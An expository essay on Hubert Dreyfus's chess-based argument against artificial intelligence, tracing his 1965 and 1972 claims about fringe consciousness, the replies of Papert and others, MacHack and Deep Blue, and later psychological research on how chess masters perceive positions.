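# Dreyfus's chess argument against AI: fringe consciousness and the limits of computers

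## What Dreyfus argued from chess in 1965 and 1972

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher and an early critic of artificial intelligence. In the 1960s he argued that a strong chess player finds the part of the board that matters before calculating any moves, through a marginal awareness of the whole position. He held that a digital computer cannot work this way because it can only handle information in separate, explicit items. His claim about people and his claim about computers need different evidence.

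Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California. Through Stuart, RAND recruited Dreyfus to evaluate the work of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research (Brey 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), Dreyfus concluded that the field had stalled after some quick successes. He later expanded the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He uses chess in both to introduce his main idea.

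### Simon's prediction and the programs of the time

In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a digital computer would be the world's chess champion, unless the rules barred it from competing. Chess programs were then far from that level. According to Dreyfus, a group at Los Alamos had a program in 1956 that played legal but poor chess on a six-by-six board. The next year Alex Bernstein's program for the IBM 704 played two "passable amateur games" on a full board. Newell, Simon and their colleague J. C. Shaw followed with a more elaborate program in 1958, and in October 1960 a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. Their own makers rated all three programs mediocre.

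A chess program that plays by calculation searches a tree whose root is the current position. Each legal move is a branch, and each reply branches again. If there are 30 legal moves at every turn, one move and one reply give 30 × 30 = 900 positions, two of each give 810,000, and three of each give 729 million. No program can follow such a tree to the end of the game, so programs stop at some depth and apply an evaluation function, a formula that scores the position from features such as how much material each side has left. To let the program reach a useful depth, programmers also add heuristics, rules of thumb for choosing which branches to examine. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had suggested in 1950 that a program look mainly at forcing moves, captures and main threats.

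A rule for skipping branches will sometimes skip the winning one. Newell saw early that a program that never considered giving up its queen would miss some brilliant combinations, while one that always considered it would waste most of its time. He proposed that the program look for queen sacrifices now and then, at random. Dreyfus found this unsatisfactory, and he was surely right, because a player wants to look for a queen sacrifice when the position calls for one. Nobody had a heuristic for recognizing such positions.

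Yet Newell, Shaw and Simon themselves estimated that a human player considers "considerably less than 100 positions" before moving, fewer than the 900 that a single move and reply produce in the example above. Simon attributed this to masters having better heuristics than programmers. If so, a researcher could hope to extract these heuristics from protocols, the records of what players say while thinking aloud, and write them into a program.

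### The undefended rook

Dreyfus took a chess player's protocol that Simon had quoted and drew the opposite lesson from it. The player first notices that an opposing rook is undefended and remarks that there must be some way to take advantage of this. He then works out that if he pushes a certain pawn and the bishop retreats, he can check with his queen and win the rook.

In the second half of this protocol, the player does what Dreyfus calls counting out, working through moves and replies explicitly, one after another. Nobody disputes that people do this, but Dreyfus was interested in how the protocol starts. The player "notices" the rook and only then begins to count. He does not report checking each enemy piece until he came to it. Dreyfus calls this first step zeroing in.

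Dreyfus writes that it is "Impossible!" for the player to have checked all the pieces without mentioning it, because the player can consider fewer than 100 positions and still needs many of them after finding the rook. This argument is weak. The figure of 100 counts positions that a player considers while analysing a move, but whether a rook has a defender is a fact about the current position. A program can establish it with a short check of which pieces bear on that square, without looking any moves ahead. Dreyfus had better examples in the same passage. Players also say that something interesting seems to be going on in one place, or that they look weak in another, and it is much harder to write down the check that would produce those remarks.

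### What James and Polanyi contributed

Dreyfus had to explain how the whole board can guide a player's attention when the player is not attending to all of it. He borrowed an idea from the American psychologist and philosopher William James, who wrote that every definite thought has a "fringe", a dim sense of how it relates to other things and where it is heading. Dreyfus used the term for marginal awareness in general. For example, we notice the ticking of a clock only when it stops, so we must have been hearing it in some way before. When we search a crowd for a friend, we are vaguely aware of all the other faces.

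Dreyfus admits that neither case is quite what he needs, because in neither does the person make positive use of what lies at the margin of attention. He therefore turns to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher. Polanyi argued that the background of attention "affects the way we see the object on which we are focusing", and that we are aware of the background mainly through this effect. Dreyfus gives the example of a house whose front looks thicker than a mere façade to someone who knows the building, because he is marginally aware of the rooms behind it. Dreyfus also cites the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which a viewer judging two lines of equal length sees them as unequal because of the small angled strokes at their ends.

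Dreyfus added the idea that the fringe guides the player's attention. He proposed that cues from all over the board stay at the margin of the player's awareness and make certain areas look promising, dangerous, or just worth a look. In a program, heuristics are supposed to do this selecting. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books loosely called ideas of this sort "Gestalt-ish", after the school of psychology that held that we perceive organised wholes before parts. The label fits, but Dreyfus describes only how a position looks to a player who has zeroed in, without explaining what happens in the brain to make it look that way.

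### The case against unconscious counting

Newell and Simon filled that gap by supposing that when a program's printed record showed steps a person solving the same problem had not reported, the person might have taken them unconsciously. On this view, the player did count his way to the rook, but too fast to notice. Dreyfus accepted this as a respectable working hypothesis because it was the simplest available, then questioned whether it held in the chess case.

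Suppose the player arrived at the rook by unconsciously counting through thousands of alternatives, quickly and accurately. Then it is hard to see why he doesn't continue that way until the best move pops into his head, instead of switching to conscious counting, which is slow and awkward. If unconscious counting can't find the best move, it is hard to see what he gains by switching to a conscious version of the same procedure. Dreyfus concluded that the unconscious and conscious procedures are different. The player uses some global process to pick out the area, then counts when he has to deal with details.

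This seriously weakens the idea that unconscious thought is simply more search of the same kind. It is much less effective against the view that there are two different computations, say a quick comparison of the position with remembered ones, followed by a slow search of a few lines. Each would be good at something the other does badly, so switching between them would make sense for the same reason as in Dreyfus's own account. He seems to have realized that he had claimed too much, since he adds in the book that these considerations don't prove the unconscious process is nondigital, but only shift the burden of proof onto those who say it must be digital.

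### From players to machines: the circle in "danger"

None of this rules out a computer that plays chess well, because a machine might find equally good moves in another way. Dreyfus conceded that he could set no limit, from the processing alone, on how close "clever heuristics" might come. He therefore needed a second argument, about the information the machine has to process. For chess, this argument depends on the word "danger".

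To score a position, a program needs explicit definitions of the things it scores. Newell, Shaw and Simon had their program value an exchange of pieces by playing out the captures on one square, assuming no indirect consequences such as pins or discovered attacks. This is crude, because whether a piece is in danger depends on what attacks and defends it, on whether the capture uncovers a check or allows a forced mate, and, in a trade, on who is ahead and who has the initiative. As the programmer refines the definition to include such factors, it takes in more of the board. Dreyfus argues that some of these factors will eventually need definitions that mention pieces in danger, making the original definition circular. If the programmer avoids the circularity by fixing some factor arbitrarily, the program will play crudely; if he doesn't, it will not be able to play at all. People don't have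 this problem because they never need a complete definition. They make "danger" as precise as the decision in front of them requires, an ability Dreyfus calls ambiguity tolerance. He says that the limit on a heuristic chess program becomes one of principle at this point.

The argument is ingenious, but chess is a poor example for it. The rules define checkmate without mentioning danger, and a forced mate is a line of play in which every reply still ends in checkmate. A program can therefore work out what a threat amounts to by playing it through, and the chain of definitions ends in positions that the rules settle. The remaining problem is that the number of lines to play through grows exponentially, which is where Dreyfus started. The other side of the dilemma doesn't prove much either. A program that cuts the loop will judge positions imperfectly, but nobody could say how imperfectly, or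 whether that loses games, without trying it. Dreyfus partly concedes this when he writes that it is "not clear" how complete a definition a good program would need.

### Where chess sits among other tasks

Towards the end of the 1965 paper, Dreyfus sorts intelligent activities into four classes by how far he thinks digital computers can go in each. The book keeps the classes but changes their order, so a class's number in the paper may not match its number in the book.

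| Class | Number in 1965 | Number in 1972 | Games in it | Prospects on a digital computer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associationistic (meaning and context do not matter) | I | I | "Geography", in which each country must begin with the last letter of the one before | Good |
| Simple-formal (exact rules, manageable calculation) | III | II | Nim, tic-tac-toe | Good |
| Complex-formal (exact rules, too many possibilities to enumerate) | IV | III | Chess, go | Amenable "to only a small extent" (1965); "only partially programmable" (1972) |
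| Nonformal (no exact rules) | II | IV | Riddles | None |

Chess and go have exact rules, as nim does, and Dreyfus says that the difference between simple and complex systems is one of degree but becomes a difference in kind in practice. Once the tree is too big to search, the programmer starts copying what people do, such as evaluating positions. Those human procedures rely on abilities that belong to the nonformal class, so chess ends up with the same problems as everyday life.

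The line between the two formal classes was not very firm. In 1965 Dreyfus grouped checkers with nim, as a game in which a program could search far enough ahead without heuristics to prune the tree. Captures are compulsory and pieces block one another, so a search could go as deep as twenty moves. By 1972 he no longer listed checkers among the simple-formal games, and he cited Arthur Samuel's checkers program as evidence that heuristics can work "to some extent" in the complex-formal class. That was a sizeable concession, because the methods he distrusted had worked in at least one game.

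### Practice, principle and the digital computer

Dreyfus writes that there will always be games that people can win and machines cannot, because any heuristic discards some combinations that a person could consider. In the next paragraph he says that for a finite formal game this is "only a practical objection", since a machine could in principle calculate the whole tree. The circularity in "danger", even if one accepts it, does not rule this out. It applies to programs that judge positions by definitions and heuristics, and a machine that calculated the whole tree would not need to judge positions.

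Dreyfus thought the limit was absolute in situations without fixed boundaries, such as betting on horses. A bettor usually goes by the horse's age, its jockey and its past performance, and Dreyfus allows that a machine restricted to such facts might do better than the average handicapper. But the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just had a fight with the owner. If the machine has to examine every fact that could conceivably matter, it will never finish calculating a single race, and if it leaves some out, it will sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Sampling the excluded facts at random does not help, because the machine would first need a list of them. No such list exists for the world as it does for chess, where a finite set of concepts fixes every possible combination.

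The book develops the example with material from a letter by the philosopher Charles Taylor, who imagines that a jockey's mother died yesterday. People often do less than their best after a bereavement, but someone storing that general fact would hardly think to file it under horse racing. A machine that instead retrieved everything connected with jockeys, men and horses would, in Taylor's example, end up with facts about centaurs. Dreyfus also makes the comparison more carefully in 1972, claiming only that the machine would sometimes do worse than a person "to whom the same information was available".

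In chess, no fact from outside the game bears on which move is best. A computer chess champion would therefore not refute the horse-racing argument, and the weak chess programs of 1965 were never much evidence for it.

Dreyfus also limited his argument to digital computers, which work in discrete steps on discrete items. He said that progress in the difficult classes "must await computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only existing prototype. He accepted that the brain obeys physics and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it by solving the equations that describe it. But he replied that nobody knew the equations and that solving even the simplest would take a prohibitive amount of time, which is again a practical objection. He also replied that a machine solving them would be processing information about chemistry, not about a rook. This second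 objection concerns whether the machine would think as the player does and has no bearing on how well it would play. In the meantime, Dreyfus recommended that humans and computers divide the work. He thought a human player who zeroed in on an area and then had a computer count out the alternatives would be "a formidable opponent".

### What changed in 1972

By the time the book came out, MacHack, a better program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT, had beaten Dreyfus. Dreyfus rated the best computer play as class C amateur at most. He insisted that his 1965 remark that no program could play even amateur chess was a report on the state of the art, not a forecast.

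Dreyfus also cited MacHack, which once calculated for fifteen minutes in a difficult tournament position, considered 26,000 alternatives and found an excellent move. A person can consider 100 or perhaps 200. Dreyfus says that the quality of the move is irrelevant, and that the gap between 26,000 and 200 suggests that people are doing something other than considering alternatives. This argument is better than the one about the rook, in which he no longer says "Impossible!" but objects only that checking every piece would require too many considerations. The gap does show that people select far more sharply than MacHack did, but a person with much better heuristics would show the same gap.

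Dreyfus now cites two chess masters who were also psychologists, Adriaan de Groot and Eliot Hearst, as evidence about the selecting itself. They described how masters take in a position as an organised pattern. His account of zeroing in is therefore more perceptual than it was in 1965. The player knows the general look of such positions and remembers the earlier moves of the game, so he sees his opponent as vulnerable in a certain area and finds the rook there. (Dreyfus and his brother later built a general theory of expertise on similar ideas.) Dreyfus also complains, as he had not in the earlier chess passage, that the programs treated each move like a problem from a book and carried nothing over from the game so far.

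Dreyfus made a more cautious claim about machines in 1972 than in 1965. In 1965 he wrote, without qualification, that a heuristic chess program that judged positions in context "presupposes ambiguity tolerance". In the corresponding passage of the book, he wrote that chess heuristics presuppose fringe consciousness "for human beings at least", and he called it an empirical question how far heuristic programming can go in games like chess before it needs such abilities. He still expected it to run into trouble sooner or later. He thought that adding more and more chess knowledge to a program was already producing an unmanageable heap of special rules. In his view, a program needed some crude first pass over the whole board that "corresponds to the master's way of seeing the board" as having promising and threatening areas. He found it hard to say what that could be, given that all computer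 calculation proceeds in discrete steps.

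## The reply that a machine can win without playing as people do

Dreyfus thought a strong chess program would need some counterpart to the master's first look at the board. The most direct reply is that a program only has to find good moves and doesn't have to find them the way people do. Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked on AI at MIT, made this case in a long and very angry memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). Its section "Computers Can't Play Chess" opens with a digression called "Nor Can Dreyfus". The memo is abusive, but its arguments are mostly good.

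### Papert's case

Papert warned against judging chess programs by introspection. How it feels to play chess doesn't show how a machine must reach the same result. Yet people who hear about a chess program recall playing chess themselves, and they find the program implausible because playing doesn't feel like running a program. Papert thought introspection a poor guide even to the brain, since a person looking at a clear blue sky sees no trace of the separate receptors in the retina.

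This reply leaves Dreyfus's description of the player who notices a rook intact and denies only that it implies a limit on machines. Dreyfus had offered separate arguments for that limit. Papert thought these rested on an "unthinkable fallacy", in which someone who can't think of an algorithm concludes that there isn't one. Dreyfus complained, for example, that computers take too long to search enormous lists, as if a machine had to read the whole telephone directory to find one number. Alphabetical order already solves that problem, and programmers had cleverer methods.

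Dreyfus had used the Müller-Lyer illusion to illustrate fringe consciousness. He wrote that a machine scanning the two lines point by point would register them as equal. Papert replied that some real programs produced an illusion in the same direction as the human one. To identify a line, a program must also examine the space around it, and what it finds there can distort the result. Papert didn't claim that human vision works this way, since nobody had a satisfactory theory of the human illusion. But an object's surroundings could evidently affect how a digital machine registered it, which is much of what Dreyfus had said the fringe does.

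Papert also denied that mutual dependence makes a problem insoluble. Dreyfus had argued that a translation program would go round in a circle, because each word's meaning depends on the context and the context depends on the words. By that reasoning, Papert said, nobody could solve x + y = 101 and x − y = 99, because each unknown depends on the other. Yet adding the equations gives x = 100, and so y = 1. He cited recursive definitions in reply to the supposed circle in defining "danger". Programmers define n factorial as n times the factorial of n − 1, and the chain stops because the factorial of 0 is 1. These examples show that a circular-looking definition can be harmless, but they don't supply a workable definition of danger. Papert granted that computing with many interdependent variables raised deep unsolved problems.

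Papert was harder on the way Dreyfus separated chess from checkers. He took 30 legal moves a turn as typical for chess and 7 for checkers, so the number of lines in a full search n turns deep grows exponentially in both games, as 30ⁿ in chess and 7ⁿ in checkers. Four turns of chess give 810,000 lines and seven turns of checkers give 823,543, so the same computer can search less than twice as deep in checkers. The twenty-move search that Dreyfus had thought feasible in checkers was also impractical. Even with only five moves a turn, it would cover about 95 trillion lines, and a computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a single move.

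Dreyfus had already said that a difference of degree between games can become a difference in kind in practice, but where that happens depends on the computer. Papert fairly complained that Dreyfus's theory of computation had room for "no number between 'twenty' and 'enormous'". Dreyfus drew conclusions about all digital computers from the machines of the first decade, without asking what a machine with a million times the capacity could do. He also passed over more ordinary explanations of why the early chess programs were bad. They had played so few games that Papert was almost sure they were full of bugs, and Samuel had put more work into checkers than any programmer of similar talent had put into chess.

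### The game against MacHack

Richard Greenblatt, a programmer and good chess player, began writing MacHack in November 1966. According to the Computer History Museum's *Getting Going*, he gave it fifty heuristics based on his own knowledge of the game. Programs of this type used a "plausible move generator" to choose which legal moves to search. Papert compared the generator to Dreyfus's "zeroing in", but warned against taking the analogy too literally.

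Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play the program in 1967. MacHack won, but the game was closer than Papert suggested when he reported that it trounced Dreyfus. According to *MacHack Attack*, Dreyfus found a move that threatened the program's queen, and MacHack escaped only by giving check after check until it could force an exchange of queens. It then took control of the game and checkmated him in the middle of the board. Dreyfus called himself a rank amateur, and *The chess game “Hubert Dreyfus vs. Mac Hack Ⅵ” (1967) annotated* (2017), written by a chess coach, describes him as simply a beginner.

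Beating a beginner is little evidence of how a program would do against masters, but MacHack's tournament results were respectable. In its first tournament, in January 1967, it lost four games and drew one, and CASTAC's *MacHack VI* gives its resulting rating as about 1200, or class D. ChessBase quotes Greenblatt as later recalling a best tournament performance of 1820 and an official rating of 1523. The official rating falls in class C, where Dreyfus put the best programs in 1972.

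SIGART, a newsletter for AI researchers, printed the game with a single comment, taken from Dreyfus's 1965 paper: "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that this was not a forecast, but Papert pointed out that "no program can" may mean either that none exists or that none is possible. The paper shows that Dreyfus meant that none existed. The newsletter had left out the first word of "Still no chess program can play even amateur chess", which he wrote in a survey of the current state of the field. He added that the championship Simon had predicted was only two years away.

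Papert's better question was whether MacHack counted as a "significant development". If Dreyfus said no, because it wasn't world champion and didn't think like a person, then the limit he set for computers lay beyond ordinary human competence, and researchers who hoped to reach that competence weren't deluding themselves. If he said yes, he had misjudged chess, and his way of locating the limit was unreliable. When Dreyfus wrote in 1972 that how far heuristic programming could go was an empirical question, he more or less accepted the second answer for chess.

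### What he did and did not predict

A more damaging misquotation has Dreyfus saying that no computer would ever beat a ten-year-old at chess. Martin and Williams (2025), in *What ChatGPT Still Can't Do (But We Might Do With It)*, traced it to his report of the Newell, Shaw and Simon program's defeat in 1960, which described only one game. In 1997 *Newsweek* reported that he had "bluntly asserted" the general claim, and CASTAC's history of MacHack says he believed a computer could not beat even a child. Daniel Dennett, a philosopher who argued with Dreyfus about AI for decades, told the BBC in 2017 that Dreyfus had said computers would never play good chess because they lacked intuition. Martin and Williams found no such statement in the 1965 paper either.

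Dreyfus listed chess among "uncomputable games". He conceded that a machine could play it perfectly in principle, but he did not expect much from any computer that people would actually build. He wrote that "the boundary is near" and that continued optimism "borders on self-delusion". Someone reading this in 1965 would not have expected a computer to become champion.

Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, analysed Dreyfus's paper as one of five predictions. *AI prediction case study 2*, the version they posted on the forum LessWrong, classifies his methods as philosophical argument, non-expert judgement and the "outside view", which means judging a project by how similar projects have gone. The outside view served Dreyfus well, since early successes had repeatedly led to promises that researchers then failed to keep, and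 Simon's ten-year forecast for chess took forty years to come true. But the philosophical argument, which was meant to show the limits of digital computers, put the limit for chess much too low.

Dreyfus's paper says that significant progress in the harder areas needs a different kind of computer, rather than better programs. That doesn't fit the more generous reading that he was criticising only the programs of 1965, which were inadequate. One famous forecast, picked out decades later, is also weak evidence of whether its author was a good forecaster.

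### How Deep Blue chose its moves

In May 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 3½–2½ in New York. Kasparov had won their match the year before 4–2, and *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* reports that most experts expected him to win again.

Deep Blue ran on 30 processors with 480 special chess chips, according to Hoekenga's *Mind over Machine* (2007). Lake (1997) puts its speed at 200 million positions a second. At that rate, it would need less than four seconds to examine the 729 million positions that can arise from three moves and three replies.

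The program compared them by working backwards. An evaluation function scored the position at the end of each line. On Kasparov's turns, the program assumed he would choose the reply that was worst for Deep Blue, and on its own turns, it took the best move available. Carrying the scores back to the current position gave every legal move a value, and Deep Blue played the move with the highest one.

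Chess programs can also skip branches using alpha-beta pruning, a technique that Dreyfus's account of heuristics leaves out. Suppose a program has found one move that keeps the game level, then finds that a second move allows a reply that wins a rook for the opponent. It can drop the second move without checking the opponent's other replies, because they can't make that move any better. This pruning never changes the result of the search, so it can't miss a queen sacrifice that the full search would have found. If the program happens to try the best moves first, it needs to score only about 54,000 of the 729 million positions. The growth is still exponential, but the program can look up to twice as deep for the same work.

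People wrote the evaluation function, deciding which features of a position counted and by how much. Before the rematch, the IBM team improved it and added chess knowledge. *What Deep Blue Learned From Grandmasters* (1997) describes fifteen months in which they redesigned the hardware, doubled its power and took the machine "to chess school". Three months before the match, they found that it sometimes registered a queen that wasn't on the board.

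Deep Blue also had a store of 700,000 grandmaster games, which Martin and Williams consider very important. When a position had occurred before, the program looked up which moves masters had played, how often, how strong those players were and how the games had ended. Moves with good records got a bonus, and sometimes Deep Blue played one without any search. It thus used human skill that nobody had put into rules. Martin and Williams think Dreyfus had overlooked this possibility. As they reconstruct his argument, he had ruled out searching the whole tree, relying on heuristics, and finding a shortcut like the one for nim. In nim, players take matches from rows, and a simple sum in binary arithmetic identifies the winning move.

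They are right that Dreyfus missed the use of recorded games, but I doubt that it was "the crucial factor", as they call it. Stored games help only while the position has occurred before, which in a master game usually means the opening. After that, Deep Blue had to search. The larger gap in Dreyfus's argument is that a machine can win without solving chess. Deep Blue only had to look far enough ahead, with a good enough evaluation, to beat a person who couldn't solve it either.

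The match was close. Kasparov resigned the second game in a position he could have drawn, and his adviser Frederic Friedel thought this cost him the match. Kasparov blundered early in the last game and resigned after about an hour. The match showed that a machine built this way could compete with the best players in the world, but six games like these couldn't show that Deep Blue was the stronger player. Later programs are far stronger than any human player.

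### The argument over what the win meant

Many commentators said that Deep Blue had no intelligence at all because it searched "blindly". In *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?*, the AI researcher Drew McDermott (1997) replied that any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that aren't intelligent themselves, just as the operations of single neurons presumably aren't intelligent. Suppose, he wrote, that a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the position with 10,000 that he has studied. We call this insight because the right position just occurs to him. If a computer made the same comparisons one by one, we would see how it worked and call it blind.

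McDermott tended to agree that grandmasters don't search as Deep Blue does, but he thought this didn't matter. He compared saying that Deep Blue doesn't really think about chess to saying that an airplane doesn't really fly because it doesn't flap its wings. He still called Deep Blue only "a little bit" intelligent, because it could neither recognise a chess piece nor talk about the game it had just won. I think this is the best version of the reply to Dreyfus, because it doesn't depend on any claim about how people play or treat success in one game as intelligence in general.

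Dennett went further. In an essay quoted in Boing Boing's *Daniel Dennett on chess, Kasparov, and Deep Blue* (2007), he denied that Kasparov's methods were entirely unlike brute-force search. So far as we know, he wrote, Kasparov's brain is a "massively parallel search engine" with outstanding techniques for pruning unlikely branches. That may be true, but Deep Blue's victory is no evidence for it, because if a machine can win without playing as people do, its winning doesn't show how people play.

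Dennett and Dreyfus had debated the match on The NewsHour with Jim Lehrer the day after it ended. Dreyfus called the result a real achievement in a domain cut off from everyday life. He said that chess is completely formal, so a fast enough computer can run through enough possibilities to find a winning line, and that everybody had known computers would eventually win. Everyday life has no such fixed set of possibilities, he argued, and computers had "always behaved miserably" there.

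Dennett accused Dreyfus of changing his standard, and said that thirty years earlier Dreyfus had been sure no machine could play chess. Dreyfus read out his sentence from 1965 and said he had been putting up with this story ever since. Dennett also thought that people speak of intuition only when they don't know how something works, and that if we didn't know how Deep Blue worked, its intuitive powers would impress us too. Dreyfus answered that the gap wasn't just due to present ignorance. People have bodies and emotions, move forward more easily than backward, and get angry when someone insults them. He thought that this background could never be stated completely as facts, and that without it no fact would seem relevant.

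Dennett and Dreyfus came closer to agreeing on whether to judge a machine by its performance. Friedel said that Kasparov felt he was facing an opponent that made plans and tried to trick him, and that Kasparov saw no reason to call the same play intelligent in a person and mere number crunching in a computer. Asked whether Deep Blue could really try to trick him, Dennett said "Certainly". Dreyfus said no, it was brute force, but he was willing to judge by performance if the test took place in the everyday world.

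Dennett was wrong about what Dreyfus had said in 1965, but partly right that he had moved the goalposts. Dreyfus's 1965 paper already included the example of betting on horses, so the argument from everyday life was not a late excuse. But he had then put chess on the difficult side of his line, and "everybody knew" is hard to reconcile with a boundary that was near. Dreyfus moved the line again at the end of the programme, when Dennett challenged him to name something that Cog, a humanoid robot at MIT, would never do. He answered that Cog would never understand natural language if it worked by symbolic rules, but he saw no reason why a computer that simulated the brain's neurons shouldn't be intelligent. In 1965 he had dismissed such a simulation as impractical.

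### The clue in the 1965 paper

Dreyfus came close to predicting how computers would win. In a 1965 footnote he observed that wherever anyone had compared programs with and without heuristics, in chess, checkers and other fields, those without had done as well or better. He concluded that programmers needed human abilities they could not program, and so he expected progress to stop. He could have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same evidence, that faster machines with fewer human rules would play better chess.

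Deep Blue only partly fits the footnote. It relied on search far more than earlier programs had, but it also used an elaborate evaluation function, and Dreyfus had listed evaluating positions among the human procedures that a digital computer could not properly take over. A fixed formula misses things that a master sees, but when the program looks many moves further ahead, some of these have turned into a captured piece or a checkmate, which even a crude formula can count.

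### People and computers on the same side

Chess players eventually tried something like the division of labour Dreyfus had recommended. In 1998 Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, each using a computer, and the match ended 3–3. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten him 4–0 in rapid games. In 2005 an online "freestyle" tournament allowed any combination of people and machines. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won it with three ordinary computers, ahead of grandmasters who also had machines.

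Dreyfus was right that such a team would be formidable, but the winners of 2005 were good at running their programs, comparing the results and deciding which lines needed a deeper search. They were not masters who saw at a glance where to look. What they did is still a kind of selection, though much less mysterious than zeroing in. Their advantage didn't last, because programs became so strong that a player who overrules one now usually chooses a worse move. In top-level correspondence chess, where players may use computers and have days for each move, nearly every game ends in a draw.

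## Whether chess masters see good moves or search for them

Dreyfus may still have been right about how people play chess, however Deep Blue played it. Since the 1940s, psychologists have studied how strong players find their moves, and his description of zeroing in has held up well. His explanation, that marginal awareness of the whole board guides the player, is much harder to test, and there is less evidence about it.

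### What masters see in five seconds

Adriaan de Groot, one of the two psychologists Dreyfus cited in 1972, gave players chess positions and asked them to think aloud while they chose a move. According to Gobet's *Forward search, pattern recognition and visualization in expert chess*, world-class players turned to the good moves much earlier than weaker experts did, though they did not consider many more moves. De Groot thought that Max Euwe, a former world champion, understood a position better after five seconds than a strong amateur did after fifteen minutes.

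De Groot then studied those first seconds directly, in an experiment that Patrick Burns (2025) describes in *Expert Intuition under Time Pressure*. Four players of different strengths saw sixteen positions for two to fifteen seconds each, talked about their first impressions, and set up the pieces again from memory. The stronger players were faster and more accurate. They remembered a position as three or four meaningful groups, such as a castled king with its pawns, while weaker players had to remember separate pieces.

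In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon repeated the test with a master, an advanced player and a beginner, and added positions with the pieces scattered at random as a control. After seeing a position from a real game for five seconds, the master reproduced far more of it than the others did, but his advantage almost disappeared with the random positions. It therefore came from knowing what chess positions tend to look like, and not from an unusual memory for pieces on squares or a generally wider awareness of the board, which would have helped him with both kinds of position.

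These experiments fit Dreyfus's description of zeroing in, but they also fit the theory of his main opponent.

### Wholes, chunks and templates

Simon thought that the groups of pieces a master recognises, which he called chunks, could explain intuition without anything mysterious. A player stores thousands of them over years of practice and associates many with a move or a plan. A certain arrangement of pawns in front of the enemy king, for example, might bring to mind the sacrifice of a bishop. The player recognises the pattern, and the idea occurs to him without his knowing where it came from. Early estimates gave an expert 50,000 to 100,000 chunks, and *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) cites a later estimate of about 300,000. A program can store such pairs of patterns and moves, so on Simon's theory a digital computer could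 in principle zero in on good moves too.

Dreyfus and his brother Stuart objected that any position contains several chunks, which will suggest several moves, and that Simon had not explained how the player chooses one. They also complained that he defined each chunk in isolation from the rest of the board. In their view, an expert stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole". In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy (2009) agree that Simon's theory has real gaps but think a better theory of the same kind can fill them.

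That theory is template theory, which Gobet developed with Simon. Chunks that occur often grow into templates, which have a fixed core and slots for the details that vary. A template might hold the usual placement of a dozen pieces in a familiar opening, with a slot for the square of a bishop whose position varies. Filling a slot takes about a quarter of a second, whereas learning a new chunk takes about eight seconds, so a master can take in most of an unfamiliar position very quickly. He then alternates between search and recognition throughout, looking ahead a few moves, recognising patterns in the position he has imagined, and using them to decide what to examine next.

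Gobet and his colleagues wrote part of the theory into a program called CHREST. Its simulated eye sees at most 25 squares at a time. When it recognises a chunk, it looks at a square where another piece of a larger familiar pattern usually stands. If the piece is there, the program recognises the larger pattern and can continue from there. After learning from master games, CHREST looked at each point for an average of 272 milliseconds, compared with 260 for human masters, and it covered a similar proportion of the important squares. So a digital program can use what it has already seen to direct its attention, without a definition of "danger" or a list of all the pieces to check. It does this in small local steps, which Dreyfus thought could not produce the master's view of the board.

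This shows that local steps could be enough, but not that people use them. Memory for scrambled positions is stronger evidence that they do. Later studies found that experts do remember these positions slightly better than novices, and CHREST has the same small advantage, because a few familiar patterns occur by chance in a random arrangement. It is hard to see how these fragments would help someone who stores only whole positions.

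CHUMP, a program related to CHREST, chose the move with the most support from the chunks it recognised, without looking ahead. This answers the brothers' question about how one move could be chosen over the others, but CHUMP played badly. It did better in positions that called for general judgement than in those that called for exact calculation, which is roughly where players say they rely on intuition. Gobet and Chassy attribute its weak play partly to the lack of search and partly to how little it had learned about chess. Neural networks have since judged positions far better than CHUMP did.

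### What players take in without looking at it

Experiments on eye movements come closer to testing for Dreyfus's fringe than experiments on memory.

Reingold, Charness and colleagues (2001), in *Visual Span in Expert Chess Players*, alternated two versions of a chess position, showing each for a second with a brief blank in between. Players had to find the one piece that changed. An eye tracker followed the player's gaze, and the computer replaced every piece outside a circular window around it with a grey blob. The researchers varied the window's size between blocks of trials and found the smallest window that let a player find the change as fast as he could with the whole board visible.

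The eight experts needed a much larger window than the eight intermediate players or the sixteen novices, so they must have been using pieces further from where they were looking. When the researchers shuffled the pieces among the same squares, the groups no longer differed. In a second experiment, players had to decide whether a king was in check on a nine-square board with one or two other pieces. Experts answered without moving their eyes from the empty centre square in 15.9% of trials, and novices in 1.6%. When the experts moved their eyes, they looked between the pieces more often than the others did. Both habits were weaker when letters replaced the usual chess symbols, so they depended partly on the familiar look of the pieces.

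Strong players thus take in a good deal that they are not looking at. But people can attend to things without looking directly at them, and in the first experiment the players were deliberately searching the board for a change. They also did not have to find a good move. In *The perceptual aspect of skilled performance in chess*, Charness, Reingold and colleagues asked players to choose a good move in each of five positions. Experts chose better moves, and chose them faster, with fewer fixations and longer eye movements. Reingold and Sheridan, reviewing this and similar work, conclude that experts look at the relevant parts of a position sooner. Something must guide their eyes there, and the obvious candidate is what they see away from the centre of their gaze. Being guided in this way is close to what Dreyfus calls zeroing in.

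A less well-known experiment from the same group best matches what Dreyfus took from Polanyi. A player saw a king and two possible attackers, one of them marked, and had to say whether the marked piece gave check. The marking helped novices because they could ignore the other piece. It did not help experts, who could not help taking the other piece into account and were slower to answer "no" when that piece was giving check. Although this habit slowed them in the experiment, in a real game it would help a player notice a threat he was not looking for.

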